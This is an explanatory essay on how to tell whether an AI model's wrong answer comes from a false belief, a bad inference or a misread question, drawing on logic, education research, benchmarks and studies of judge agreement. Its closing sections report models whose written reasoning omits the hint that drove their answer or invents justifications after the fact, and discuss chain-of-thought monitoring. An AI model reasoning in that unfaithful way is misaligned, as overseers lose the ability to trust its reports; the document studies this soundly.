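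An examiner could diagnose the error in one of their examples in several ways. Marla is in Denver for a two-year programme, and the models were asked where she has her legal home. Many chose Montana because the programme was only two years long. The right answer was Denver, since her uncertain plans counted as an intention to stay there indefinitely. The models may have held the false belief that people always leave after a short programme. They may have made an invalid inference from the length of the programme to Marla's intentions. Or they may have misread the rule by taking "indefinitely" to mean "for ever".

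Treating all such errors as incomplete premises has two problems. First, the researchers supplied the relevant legal rules with each question so that the models wouldn't have to remember them, so leaving out a rule doesn't show that a model lacked knowledge. Second, the category's description includes a special case in which sufficient premises still lead to a wrong conclusion, which means no premise is missing. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge, which used GPT-4o, struggled to decide whether a model's premises were sufficient.

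### Why some rules cannot be premises

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described what happens when someone insists on turning every step into a premise. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) If two things both equal a third thing, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third thing.
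- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant another premise, (C) "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise agrees, then points out that it could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. It needs (D) "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and then E. Months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps in his notebook and has several million to go.

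Carroll's dialogue drew no replies in his lifetime but later became a classic of the philosophy of logic, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The lesson usually drawn from it is that a reasoner must at some point move from premises to a conclusion without another premise that permits the move. A system with beliefs but no way of drawing conclusions from them would never reach an answer. Some steps in its reasoning must therefore be operations it performs rather than beliefs it holds, and it can perform them badly.

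Carroll's point doesn't refute the sceptic on the whale shark. The sceptic needs to add only one premise to make the argument valid. Carroll shows that some rules are not premises, but he doesn't show whether the rule in a particular error is one of those rules.

The construction works less well when a conclusion contradicts the premises. Claude 3.5 stated that *Ben 10* began in December 2005, then concluded that this fell between 2001 and 2003. To make that step valid, the sceptic must add a premise such as "if a series began in December 2005, it began between 2001 and 2003". Claude would then have contradictory beliefs, unless it also believed that 2005 comes before 2003. Stich reports Quine's observation that blatant inconsistency is the best evidence that we have misdescribed someone's beliefs. Adding a premise out of charity therefore gains nothing if it makes Claude's beliefs contradictory,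 and "inference error" is the simpler diagnosis here.

Hitchcock also ends up rejecting the search for missing premises. People who argue this way are not aware of having left anything out, even when reasoning privately. He concludes that no premise is missing, and that the generalisation behind an argument is better understood as a licence to draw the conclusion. *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes a more radical suggestion by Dan Levi, who argued in 1995 that the problem arises only because analysts insist on arranging arguments into premises and conclusions.

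### Errors that occur together

Experiments on syllogisms, arguments with two premises that share a term, can test Henle's explanation. A common suggestion was that people *convert* premises, for example by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. Dickstein (1978), in *Error processes in syllogistic reasoning*, points out that this can't account for people's errors on 32 of the 45 pairs of premises from which no conclusion of the required form follows. He analysed 22 Wellesley College students' answers to those 32 pairs. The problems used letters instead of real things, so the students' beliefs about the world could not help or mislead them. The instructions also told them that "some" meant "at least some", which should have prevented the misunderstanding described above.

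Dickstein proposed that different pairs of premises lead to different errors. One error is to treat a term shared by both premises as if it referred to the same things each time. For example, "some fish are longer than a bus" and "some pets are fish" don't imply that some pets are longer than a bus, because the pet fish may not include any of the long ones. When both premises had the form "some A are B", students drew the invalid conclusion 47.7% of the time.

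Another error is to assume that two things can be related only through the term that links the premises. No birds are fish and no whale sharks are birds, but it doesn't follow that no whale sharks are fish. Students drew this kind of conclusion from 23.9% of such pairs of premises.

If these are separate errors, a student who makes one should not be especially likely to make the other. Dickstein measured this with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Scores on problems that should produce the same error had median correlations of 0.77 for the first error and 0.65 for the second. Total scores on the two groups of problems had a correlation of only 0.16.

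One form of problem could produce two different wrong answers. Given "some fish are warm-blooded" and "no whales are fish", a student might conclude that no whales are warm-blooded, which is the second error again. Or the student might work backwards to the valid conclusion that some warm-blooded things are not whales, then wrongly reverse it to "some whales are not warm-blooded". The more often students gave the "no whales" answer, the worse they did on the other problems that invite the second error (a correlation of −0.80), but how often they gave it was hardly related to their scores on the pets-and-buses type (−0.13). Which wrong answer a student gave was therefore a clue to its cause.

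The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only 22 students, although three other samples showed the same order of difficulty. Henle also has a good reply, because Dickstein has ruled out converted premises as an explanation but not added ones. Dickstein himself says that the conclusion follows logically if the student assumes that the shared term refers to the same things in both premises, so his first error is as much an added premise as a bad step.

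Still, the correlations show that students had different faults, a point the sceptic's construction leaves open. Each student's other answers showed which fault they had, whether we call it a false assumption or a bad step.

### Asking about the missing premise

The same approach can test the premise the sceptic adds. If a system believes the premise, it should assert it when asked about it alone and apply it to new subjects. If the system does neither, the examiner probably invented the premise.

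The premise has to be general enough to apply to other cases. A system that already thinks whale sharks are warm-blooded will probably agree that if they are fish and some fish are warm-blooded, they are warm-blooded. It would probably also agree that they are warm-blooded if Paris is in France, so its agreement shows only that it accepts the conclusion. Hitchcock's generalisations are more useful because they lead to different predictions.

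The table shows what to expect from a system that answered "yes" after reasoning from "some fish". The last question uses invented names, so the system can't answer it from stored facts.

| What the system relied on | Is a whale shark warm-blooded? (asked again) | Is a cod warm-blooded? | Some zorps are striped, and Pim is a zorp. Must Pim be striped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale sharks are among the warm-blooded fish | Yes | No | No |
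| All fish are warm-blooded | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is true of some members of a group is true of every member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing lasting; the error was a slip | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |

The first two rows describe knowledge errors. The sceptic's case still holds for the third, because a faulty rule about groups could be a false belief about logic or a habit of drawing bad conclusions. The examiner can ask whether whatever is true of some members of a group is true of all of them. If the system says no but keeps making the same mistake about zorps and cod, it is following a rule that it doesn't believe, which is an inference error. If it says yes, both descriptions fit, and more questions of this kind may never show which is right. Defining a knowledge error as a false belief about the *world* favours calling this an inference error too, but that is a choice of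 terminology.

These tests provide evidence but not proof, because a model may not use the facts it states. It could also deny that all fish are warm-blooded and still rely on that claim when it answers a question about sharks. Asking about the claim in several wordings and settings reduces this risk.

An examiner who has only one "yes", with no explanation and no chance to ask again, can't choose between the rows, so the sceptic is right about that case. It can easily happen when the only record is a single conversation with a model that its developer has since replaced. With access to the same model, the examiner can rule out most of the rows by asking a few more questions, though people may still disagree about what to call the one that is left.

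## Whether a misread question can be told from a bad inference

Asking a system more questions helps only if the system interprets them as the examiner intended. In the whale shark example, a misreading of the question and a bad inference from the animal's name could lead to almost identical explanations. Education researchers faced this problem with pupils long before language models existed.

### Newman's interview

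In 1976 M. A. Newman, a lecturer in reading education, gave 917 sixth-grade pupils in Melbourne a test of 40 maths questions. *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks* (Clements, 1980) reports that within a fortnight, Newman and trained assistants interviewed 124 of the lowest scorers about the questions they had got wrong. The pupil first tried each question again without help. The interviewer then made five requests and took the first stage at which the pupil failed as the diagnosis.

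Newman published the results in 1977. The last column of the table shows Clements's later figures for 280 seventh-graders of mixed ability.

| Stage | What the pupil had to do | Newman's low scorers (3,002 errors) | Clements's seventh-graders (2,022 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the question aloud | 13% | 2% |
| Comprehension | Say what the question is asking | 22% | 9% |
| Transformation | Say how to find the answer | 12% | 27% |
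| Process skills | Work it out, explaining each step | 26% | 26% |
| Encoding | Write down the answer | 2% | 1% |
| Carelessness or lack of motivation | Could arise at any stage | 25% | 35% |

The first two rows cover about a third of the low scorers' errors, but not all of these are misreadings as defined here. One of Clements's examples does fit the definition. Sam goes to bed at ten to nine, and John goes 15 minutes later. A pupil who is asked when John goes to bed answers "15", which would be right if the question were how much later John goes.

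In another example, a fourteen-year-old boy put three fractions in the wrong order. Clements guessed from the written answer that the boy thought a larger denominator always makes a smaller fraction. In the interview, the boy knew he had to put the fractions in order, but he read 2/5 as "two-five", had no idea what it meant, and said he had guessed. Clements classed this as a comprehension error. Under the definitions used here, it is a knowledge error, because the boy was trying to answer the question asked.

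The main objection to the method is that it examines a second attempt. Pupils repeated just over 70% of their errors in the interview, so more than a quarter disappeared. If a pupil misread a word during the test and read it correctly two weeks later, the error would probably look careless. Clements admits that calling an error careless amounts to saying that nobody knows its cause.

Stopping at the first failure also hides later ones. In a study of multi-step problems, a teacher named Casey had interviewers help pupils past each failure and then continue. Pupils had made three or more errors on 38% of the questions they got wrong, so correcting a misreading doesn't guarantee a right answer.

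### Walk or drive to the car wash?

Hu and colleagues, whose Scientist QA test appears above, also built Real-Life Constrained QA (July 2026), a test about everyday choices. Each of its 500 scenarios has two options, and a familiar association makes the wrong one tempting. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong option in 3.6% of scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 36.4%.

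In one scenario, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund. A model was asked what to submit to payroll and chose the original. That is the right answer for the toll agency, so the model may have misread who the receipt was for. In another scenario, maintenance staff need to try a key blank in a mower's fuel cap, and a model advised them to leave the mower behind. The scenario doesn't say that they need the mower with them, so the model would have had to infer this.

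Hu and colleagues say that the deciding condition is stated in the prompt, but they also removed questions that made it too explicit. Their error rates therefore combine questions where a model had to read the condition with questions where it had to infer it.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The paper reports that versions of the question spread on social media in February 2026, and that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

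A model that says "walk" may have misread the goal and answered a question about how a person should travel 50 metres. It may have understood that the user wants a clean car but failed to infer that the car must make the trip. Or it may have followed a habit of recommending walking for short distances, which is roughly how Hu and colleagues explain the error. The habit doesn't exclude the other two explanations, since it could cause a model either to misread the goal or to skip the inference.

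Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 40 times, with a distance of 100 metres and no guidance on how to reason. The model never recommended driving. When Jo replied "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it corrected itself 39 times. This evidence has the same weakness as Newman's interview, and Jo concedes that the follow-up question was leading. The model had not just assumed that the car was already at the car wash, because it recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials even when Jo told it that the car was parked in the driveway.

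The experiment produced 58 failures across all its versions. In about 70% of them, Claude reasoned only about the distance, which fits any of the three explanations. In about 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One response suggested driving the car through the wash bay on arrival. The failures in which Claude acknowledged where the car had to be are inference errors, because it stated the deciding fact and then drew a conclusion that conflicted with it.

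Li and colleagues looked for the habit by testing seven open models on trips to the car wash and, for comparison, to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that had inferred that the car must be at the car wash should favour driving there equally strongly at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations. Six models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always favoured driving to the car wash, but had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

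This is good evidence that the answer depends mainly on distance, but it doesn't rule out misreading. A model that had overlooked the goal would treat both trips as ordinary journeys and produce the same pattern. All seven models leaned more towards driving for the car wash than for the coffee shop, so the goal may have had some influence, but the word "car" could have had the same effect by association.

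Right answers are hard to interpret too. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden condition, just as wanting a gift card from the car wash would remove the need for the car. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly almost every time the condition applied, but in 18% of its responses after the edit, it still acted as if the condition applied. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 92% of the time when the condition applied and made this error in 31% of its responses after the edit. For human raters, the figures were 96% and 10%. Some of the models' right answers may therefore have come from a general preference for the cautious option.

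### Solving a more familiar puzzle

A model's moves in a puzzle can reveal how it understood the rules. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes a puzzle called Swap, in which the player rearranges coloured tiles by moving any tile into the one empty slot. In the familiar sliding puzzle, by contrast, only tiles next to the empty slot can move.

The researchers examined 35 Swap failures each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5-241B, and attributed 67.1% of them to misunderstanding the task. On the easier boards, both models played as if only neighbouring tiles could move. Their moves made sense for the sliding puzzle, so these failures are much clearer cases of misreading than "walk" is.

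The models differed greatly, which the pooled figure doesn't show. Ge and colleagues also report how many failures each model had in this category across all five planning puzzles. Those totals imply that misunderstanding accounted for at least 33 of InternVL's 35 Swap failures, but only 12 to 14 of Gemini's. As in Newman's method, each failure was assigned to the earliest category that explained it, so some of these models may also have planned badly. The newer GPT-6 Astra matched human players on the easier Swap boards.

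A model can also lose track of a task it understood at first. In a different puzzle, one model stated the rules correctly on its first turn, then began describing the board as a scene of a robotic arm picking up objects. An examiner who checked its understanding only at the start would have missed this.

Some models replace a condition after reading it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes how reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B, handled altered versions of well-known problems. In a puzzle about breeding rabbits, a model changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile", which restored the standard version. Another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

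These models changed the task, as Henle thought people often do. They wrongly inferred that the user had made a mistake, so they answered a different question. Their errors are therefore misreadings caused by a bad inference.

### Testing how a model read the question

The most obvious test is to have the model restate the question before answering. Jo tried something similar, telling Claude to set out the situation and the task first. Claude then correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. In those 17, it described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person.

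"Get your car to the car wash" is more than a restatement, so what looks like evidence of misreading may not be. The user said only that they wanted to wash the car, so the model had already made the inference it would otherwise have missed, that the car has to be at the car wash. Asking what result the user wants would be more informative. The answer "a clean car" would show that the model had understood the goal, without revealing whether it had made that inference.

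A model may state something accurately and still not use it. In a follow-up experiment, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given only these instructions. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials. Seven of those 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of the seven clearly recommended driving. The other four correct answers never mentioned this requirement.

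Restating the question can also change the answer, because the model builds on what it has just written. An examiner can avoid this by asking for the restatement in a separate conversation, then giving the model only the restatement in a new session. If the restatement is "What is the best way to travel 50 metres?" and the model again answers "walk", it probably misread the original question. If the restatement keeps the goal of washing the car and the model still answers "walk", a bad inference is more likely. If it now answers "drive", the result is unclear, since the new wording may have prevented a misreading or made the inference easier.

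The examiner should repeat the procedure several times, because the model may read the question differently in each session. A restatement that copies most of the original wording shows little about how the model read the question. In the whale shark example, the examiner could ask which animal the question is about and what kind of animal it is. The answer "a whale" suggests a misreading, while "a whale shark, which is a kind of whale" suggests a false belief.

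Removing irrelevant detail can show what caused a model's error. When Li and colleagues hid or replaced the distance in the car wash question, all seven models moved towards recommending driving. Changing the words about the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. If a model answers correctly without the distracting detail, it must have the necessary knowledge. But the detail could have interfered with either its reading of the question or its later reasoning, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two.

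For puzzles, the examiner can keep the rules and change the setting so that it no longer resembles anything well known. If the model then follows the rules, the resemblance probably caused the error. If it fails in both settings, it might not plan well enough to solve either. Ge and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced the picture of the Swap board with a symbolic description. Success rose from 13% to 47% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell from 13% to 8% for InternVL. The description made the board look less like a sliding puzzle, but it also meant the models didn't have to interpret a picture, so either change could explain Gemini's improvement.

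### Ambiguous and faulty questions

Some questions are easy to misread even though they have a correct reading. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gives the example of a driver who sees a cow on an unlit road with no moon and the headlights off. Most people picture the scene at night, but nothing in the question rules out daytime.

Other questions allow more than one reading. In another of Clements's examples, the question's writer has 24 sweets, wants 12 children to have the same number each, and asks how many each child will get. A pupil answered "one", explaining that he would keep the other twelve. The teacher marked the answer wrong, but it fits the wording. Clements puts such errors in a separate category because the fault lies with whoever wrote the question.

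An examiner should therefore check that people agree on what a question means before calling an answer a misreading. Li and colleagues showed 141 candidate scenarios to human raters, who could answer "both", "depends" or "neither" instead of choosing an action. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the action and it passed several other checks, which left 100.

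Hu and colleagues relied on proofreading by Claude and on removing weak questions by hand. In one of their published examples, the task is to choose how to tell a busy projection operator, during a live show, where the backup cable is. The keyed answer is to send a chat message, but someone who thinks the operator might miss it could reasonably choose to walk over. A model that makes the same choice may have understood the question. Both tests also force a choice between two options, so a model can't ask what the user meant.

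*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a request is faulty and they are free to object. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water. Each includes irrelevant numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined 54.8% of the time, and went ahead without mentioning any problem 31.1% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7 identified the problem and declined only 8.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that had already defeated a strong model, so models probably do much better in ordinary use.

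Models also noticed the problem and complied anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of cases. These responses aren't misreadings, because the model had recognised the problem. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognised the problem and promptly declined. Dividing the 44.0% by all the cases in which it either knowingly complied or declined gives about 62%. The same correction lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 from 53.1% to about 20%.

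The researchers then asked four of the models about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, using requests the models had knowingly gone along with. The models identified the problem in more than 90% of cases, which is unsurprising because they had already noticed it once. The researchers did not repeat this test on the requests where a model had never mentioned a problem, which are the cases where it could have misread the request, missed an inference or lacked the knowledge.

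## Whether judges agree on the kind of error and can trust the written reasoning

In most studies of AI errors, a person or another model reads the system's written reasoning once and picks a label from a list, without asking the system more questions that could narrow down what went wrong. The label is useful only if other judges would pick the same one and the reasoning shows how the system reached its answer.

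### One mistake, several labels

Suppose someone asks how much fence they need around a circular pond with a radius of 3 metres. A model writes that the circumference of a circle is πr² and answers 9π metres. The correct formula is 2πr, which gives 6π metres. Under the definitions used here, this is a knowledge error, because the model calculated correctly from a false statement about circles.

Other schemes label the pond mistake differently. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into five categories. Its "conceptual" category covers any missing or misused fact, formula or theorem, and one example is using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups 23 types of error into broader categories. It puts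 misapplied theorems under knowledge, misapplied formulas under calculation and misunderstood principles under understanding, so the pond mistake could go in any of the three.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses "factual errors" for wrong arithmetic, misapplied formulas, false recall and invalid steps. That single label was enough for the paper's purpose of comparing faulty steps with sound ones. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues, 2025) derived seven labels by grouping models' own comments on their wrong answers. None of them covers false beliefs, and the closest is "incorrect method", which means using a correct formula that is irrelevant to the question.

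The table applies each scheme to the pond mistake and to two other examples from Barua and colleagues.

| Scheme | Uses πr² for a circumference | From "if A then B", concludes "if B then A" | Works out 3 × 7 as 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Knowledge, calculation or understanding | Logical | Calculation |
| Barua and colleagues | Conceptual | Reasoning | Calculation |
| Jeong and colleagues | Factual | Factual | Factual |
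| Singha Roy and colleagues | Incorrect method | Incorrectly applied method (closest fit) | Calculation |

Even a single scheme can be hard to apply. Barua and colleagues also have a category for misunderstood problems, with the example of a model that calculates an area when asked for a perimeter. A circumference is the perimeter of a circle, so the bare answer "9π" fits both categories. To choose between them, a judge has to know whether the model was trying to calculate a circumference or an area.

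How each kind of error is classified affects the totals. In physics, chemistry and biology, He and colleagues attributed 20.4% of errors to understanding and 17.3% to knowledge. A misunderstood scientific principle is a false belief, and counting all the understanding errors as knowledge errors would raise the knowledge share to 37.7%. Moving misapplied theorems out of the knowledge category would lower that share. He and colleagues also list false assumptions under logical errors, although a false assumption is a false premise rather than a faulty inference.

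The studies also differ in how many labels an answer can have. Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the one mistake that did most to cause the wrong answer, while Nyandwi and colleagues allowed several labels.

### How often judges agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

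Suppose two judges label 100 errors as either knowledge errors or inference errors. Each judge uses each label 50 times, and they agree on 70 errors. If they had assigned the labels at random, they would have agreed on about 50, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts use 0.80.

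Kappa can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If both judges call 90 of the 100 errors inference errors, they would agree on about 82 by chance. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 92 to 99% of labels, but their kappas ranged from −0.014 to 0.197 because almost every label was "correct". A reader therefore needs both the kappa and the percentage agreement.

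*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares the judgments of native speakers of 11 languages with those of a model judge on the same answers. They agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.8% of cases. For the wrong answers, they also judged whether the failure was a "compositional collapse", and they agreed on only 50.7%, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance. The model used the label almost twice as often as the people did.

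In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a model had solved a riddle, but less well on which of 13 error types applied. The guidelines left some choices open to interpretation, such as whether to label a wrong answer "hallucinated" or the wrong example of the right category.

Clearer categories seem to help judges agree. For *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), legal experts helped refine nine types of error in answers about Vietnamese law. Pairs of law students then labelled 480 answers, and their agreement was good even before they discussed their differences. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of compressed language models, reports the highest agreement between two people.

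In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model and two people judged whether each of 17 error codes applied to recorded attempts by AI agents. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of the decisions, but the reported kappa implies that chance would have produced about 74% agreement. The model matched one person on 91.5% of decisions and the other on 84.5%, so how good a judge it seems depends partly on which person it is compared with.

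| Study | Judges | Kappa for whether the answer was right | Kappa for the kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* | People and a model | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| *CulturalRiddles* | People | 0.59 to 1.00, depending on the community | 0.31 or 0.41, depending on the treatment of partial credit |
| *AlphaDiana* | People and a model | | 0.538 |
| *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* | People | | 0.72 |
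| *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* | People | | 0.906 |

The studies used different categories and different material, so the last column can't be used to rank the judges. It does show that people can label errors consistently under some schemes, and that agreement on whether an answer is wrong is a poor guide to agreement on why. None of the five studies divided errors exactly into knowledge errors, inference errors and misreadings.

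*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) comes closer to testing agreement on the kind of error, since its three human evaluators marked both faulty premises and errors inherited from earlier steps. Pairs of evaluators agreed 89 to 93% of the time. These are raw percentages, though, and could mostly reflect easy decisions about steps with no errors. BaRDa favours examples on which crowdworkers agreed, so its high-quality labels have a related weakness.

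Jeong and colleagues tested an easier version of the task by having people sort correct reasoning into eight operations, including recalling a fact and deducing a conclusion. Three annotators labelled each of 84 passages, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.666. GPT-5 matched the majority label for 64 of the 84. Judges therefore don't always agree on how to classify reasoning, even when it is correct.

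### Models as judges

Researchers use models as judges because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to label 30,000 outputs and checked it by having a second model label 600 of them. The two models agreed on 71.3% of those 600 outputs and on 90.3% of the ones with no failure. Agreement fell to 38.8% for "premise hijacking" and to zero for "confidence snowballing", in which one early error silently spreads through the later steps. The human labelers' kappa of 0.906 shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that these models did.

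Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of three other models on 600 answers to maths problems. Across all the labels, average agreement was 84 to 89%, and kappa was 0.46 to 0.56. Their human check gave a much higher kappa of 0.902 but covered only six of the many things GPT-4o had labelled. Barua and colleagues had native speakers review 20 of Gemini's labels in each of four languages and reported "high agreement" without giving a figure. In their study, reasoning errors fell from 47.6% to 34.4% of all errors when a model reasoned in the language of the question instead of English. Without a measure of agreement, it is hard to say how much of that difference could come from the judge.

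A model judge can also report an error that doesn't exist. In *CulturalRiddles*, individual model judges rejected 25 to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. Model judges also seem less reliable on harder material. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that a model's labels matched people's least often on the most difficult of three collections of multi-step questions.

A judge has to find an error before it can name the kind. He et al. asked models to find every faulty section in long reasoning written by early reasoning models. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, correctly identified the first faulty section 57% of the time and DeepSeek R1 30% of the time, though both models are now old.

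*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models solve maths problems with how well they grade solutions. The researchers took correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer. In some, they removed a premise from the question, so the solution relied on information the question no longer gave. In others, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, or replaced the argument with one that assumed its own conclusion. Graders were supposed to give full marks to sound solutions and anything less to flawed ones.

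| Task | 195 people | Nine reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | At least 94.7% |
| Grade a sound solution | 83.1% | At least 90.5% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | At least 97.4% |
| Grade a flawed solution with the right answer | 74.5% | 25.2 to 83.4% |

On the last task, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored lowest. People did better than most of the models on that task, but the comparison favours people because they graded only primary-school problems. The models also graded harder competition problems, and did worse on those. Claude Fable 5 scored higher than people on all four tasks.

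Some of the flaws are also debatable. People were close to chance at spotting deleted steps, but most everyday arguments leave steps out, so a grader could reasonably accept a missing step. Another solution uses grand invented principles to assert that a collection of 60 vehicles contains 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, saying it contained a valid equation. Sun and colleagues object that the solution never wrote the equation, but it does say that 20 and its double make 60, which is the same equation in words.

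A model can recognise that a solution is flawed by solving the problem itself and noticing that the answers differ. It doesn't have to find the faulty step, and Sun and colleagues did not ask it to name the kind of error, so the 97.4% doesn't show that it can diagnose wrong answers.

### Reasons written to fit an answer

Sun and colleagues also tested why the models missed the flaws. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the steps. This changed 50.5 to 87.3% of the verdicts. They then kept the original text but replaced the model's internal activity at the answer with its activity from the altered version, which changed 52.2 to 85.6%.

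It is reasonable to reject a solution whose answer is wrong, but the models' reasons changed too. Before the swap, they overlooked or excused the faulty steps. Afterwards, they criticised the same steps much more often. Someone reading the written reasoning would think the model reached its verdict by judging the steps, but its view of the steps depended partly on the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found something similar when models answer questions. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or the answer itself in the question's metadata. They selected cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, then checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases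 and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Models can also adjust their reasons to fit an answer when the prompt contains no hint. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of questions in separate conversations, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, sometimes changing the facts they cited. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of contradiction on 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

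The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible. The hint test covers only cases where a hint had changed the answer, so the 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model's ordinary reasoning is misleading. The paired questions suggest that one form of after-the-fact justification was very rare in that model.

A false premise in the written reasoning may be a justification that the model added to fit its answer. For example, a system might lean towards "yes" on the whale shark question because the word "whale" is strongly associated with warm-blooded animals, then write "whale sharks are mammals" to support that answer. An examiner who trusted this reasoning would diagnose a false belief that the system may not hold. An invalid step can also be a justification added to fit the answer, and correcting either the premise or the step might leave the answer unchanged.

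Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o flag reasoning that seemed to work backwards from the answer. But a judge can flag only what shows in the text, and a good justification of an answer already chosen looks like an ordinary argument, even to a careful reader. The text may also be incomplete. For closed models that hide their full reasoning, Sun and colleagues had to analyse the summaries that the companies provide. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 to classify how the models had justified their grades, and its labels matched manual labels on 74% of a sample of 100.

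A better check is to edit the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's written steps and let it continue. The answer changed often on some tasks but seldom on others. An examiner can instead correct a mistake, such as by replacing "whale sharks are mammals" with "whale sharks are fish". If the system still answers "yes", the original premise probably did not decide the answer. If it now answers "no", the premise probably mattered, although the correction may also have supplied a fact that the system would not have recalled.

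### When the model needs its steps

The main reply to these doubts is that a language model does limited computation for each token, so in a long problem it has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). If the model could not have reached its answer without the written steps, those steps are much better evidence of how it got there.

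Chen and colleagues' results seem to count against this, because both models mentioned the hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. But the hints gave away the answer, so a model could use one without solving the problem. The evaluation group METR tested this explanation in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the hints too complicated to use without working through them. The models then almost always showed that work in their reasoning.

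An examiner therefore has to check whether the model needed the steps to produce this particular answer, regardless of how hard people find the question. One way is to ask the question several times with reasoning switched off. If the model gives the same wrong answer, it probably didn't need the steps. If its answers change, the reasoning made a difference, though the examiner still has to find out which part of it did.

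By this standard, written reasoning is weak evidence in the whale shark case, because a model can easily answer "yes" without any steps. It is stronger evidence for some other factual questions, since Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning often helps models recall facts they otherwise can't produce. It is strongest in long calculations. If a model miscopies a number on the second line and every later result depends on that number, the model is very unlikely to have reached its answer another way and invented the mistake afterwards.

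## Whether knowledge and inference are separate inside the network

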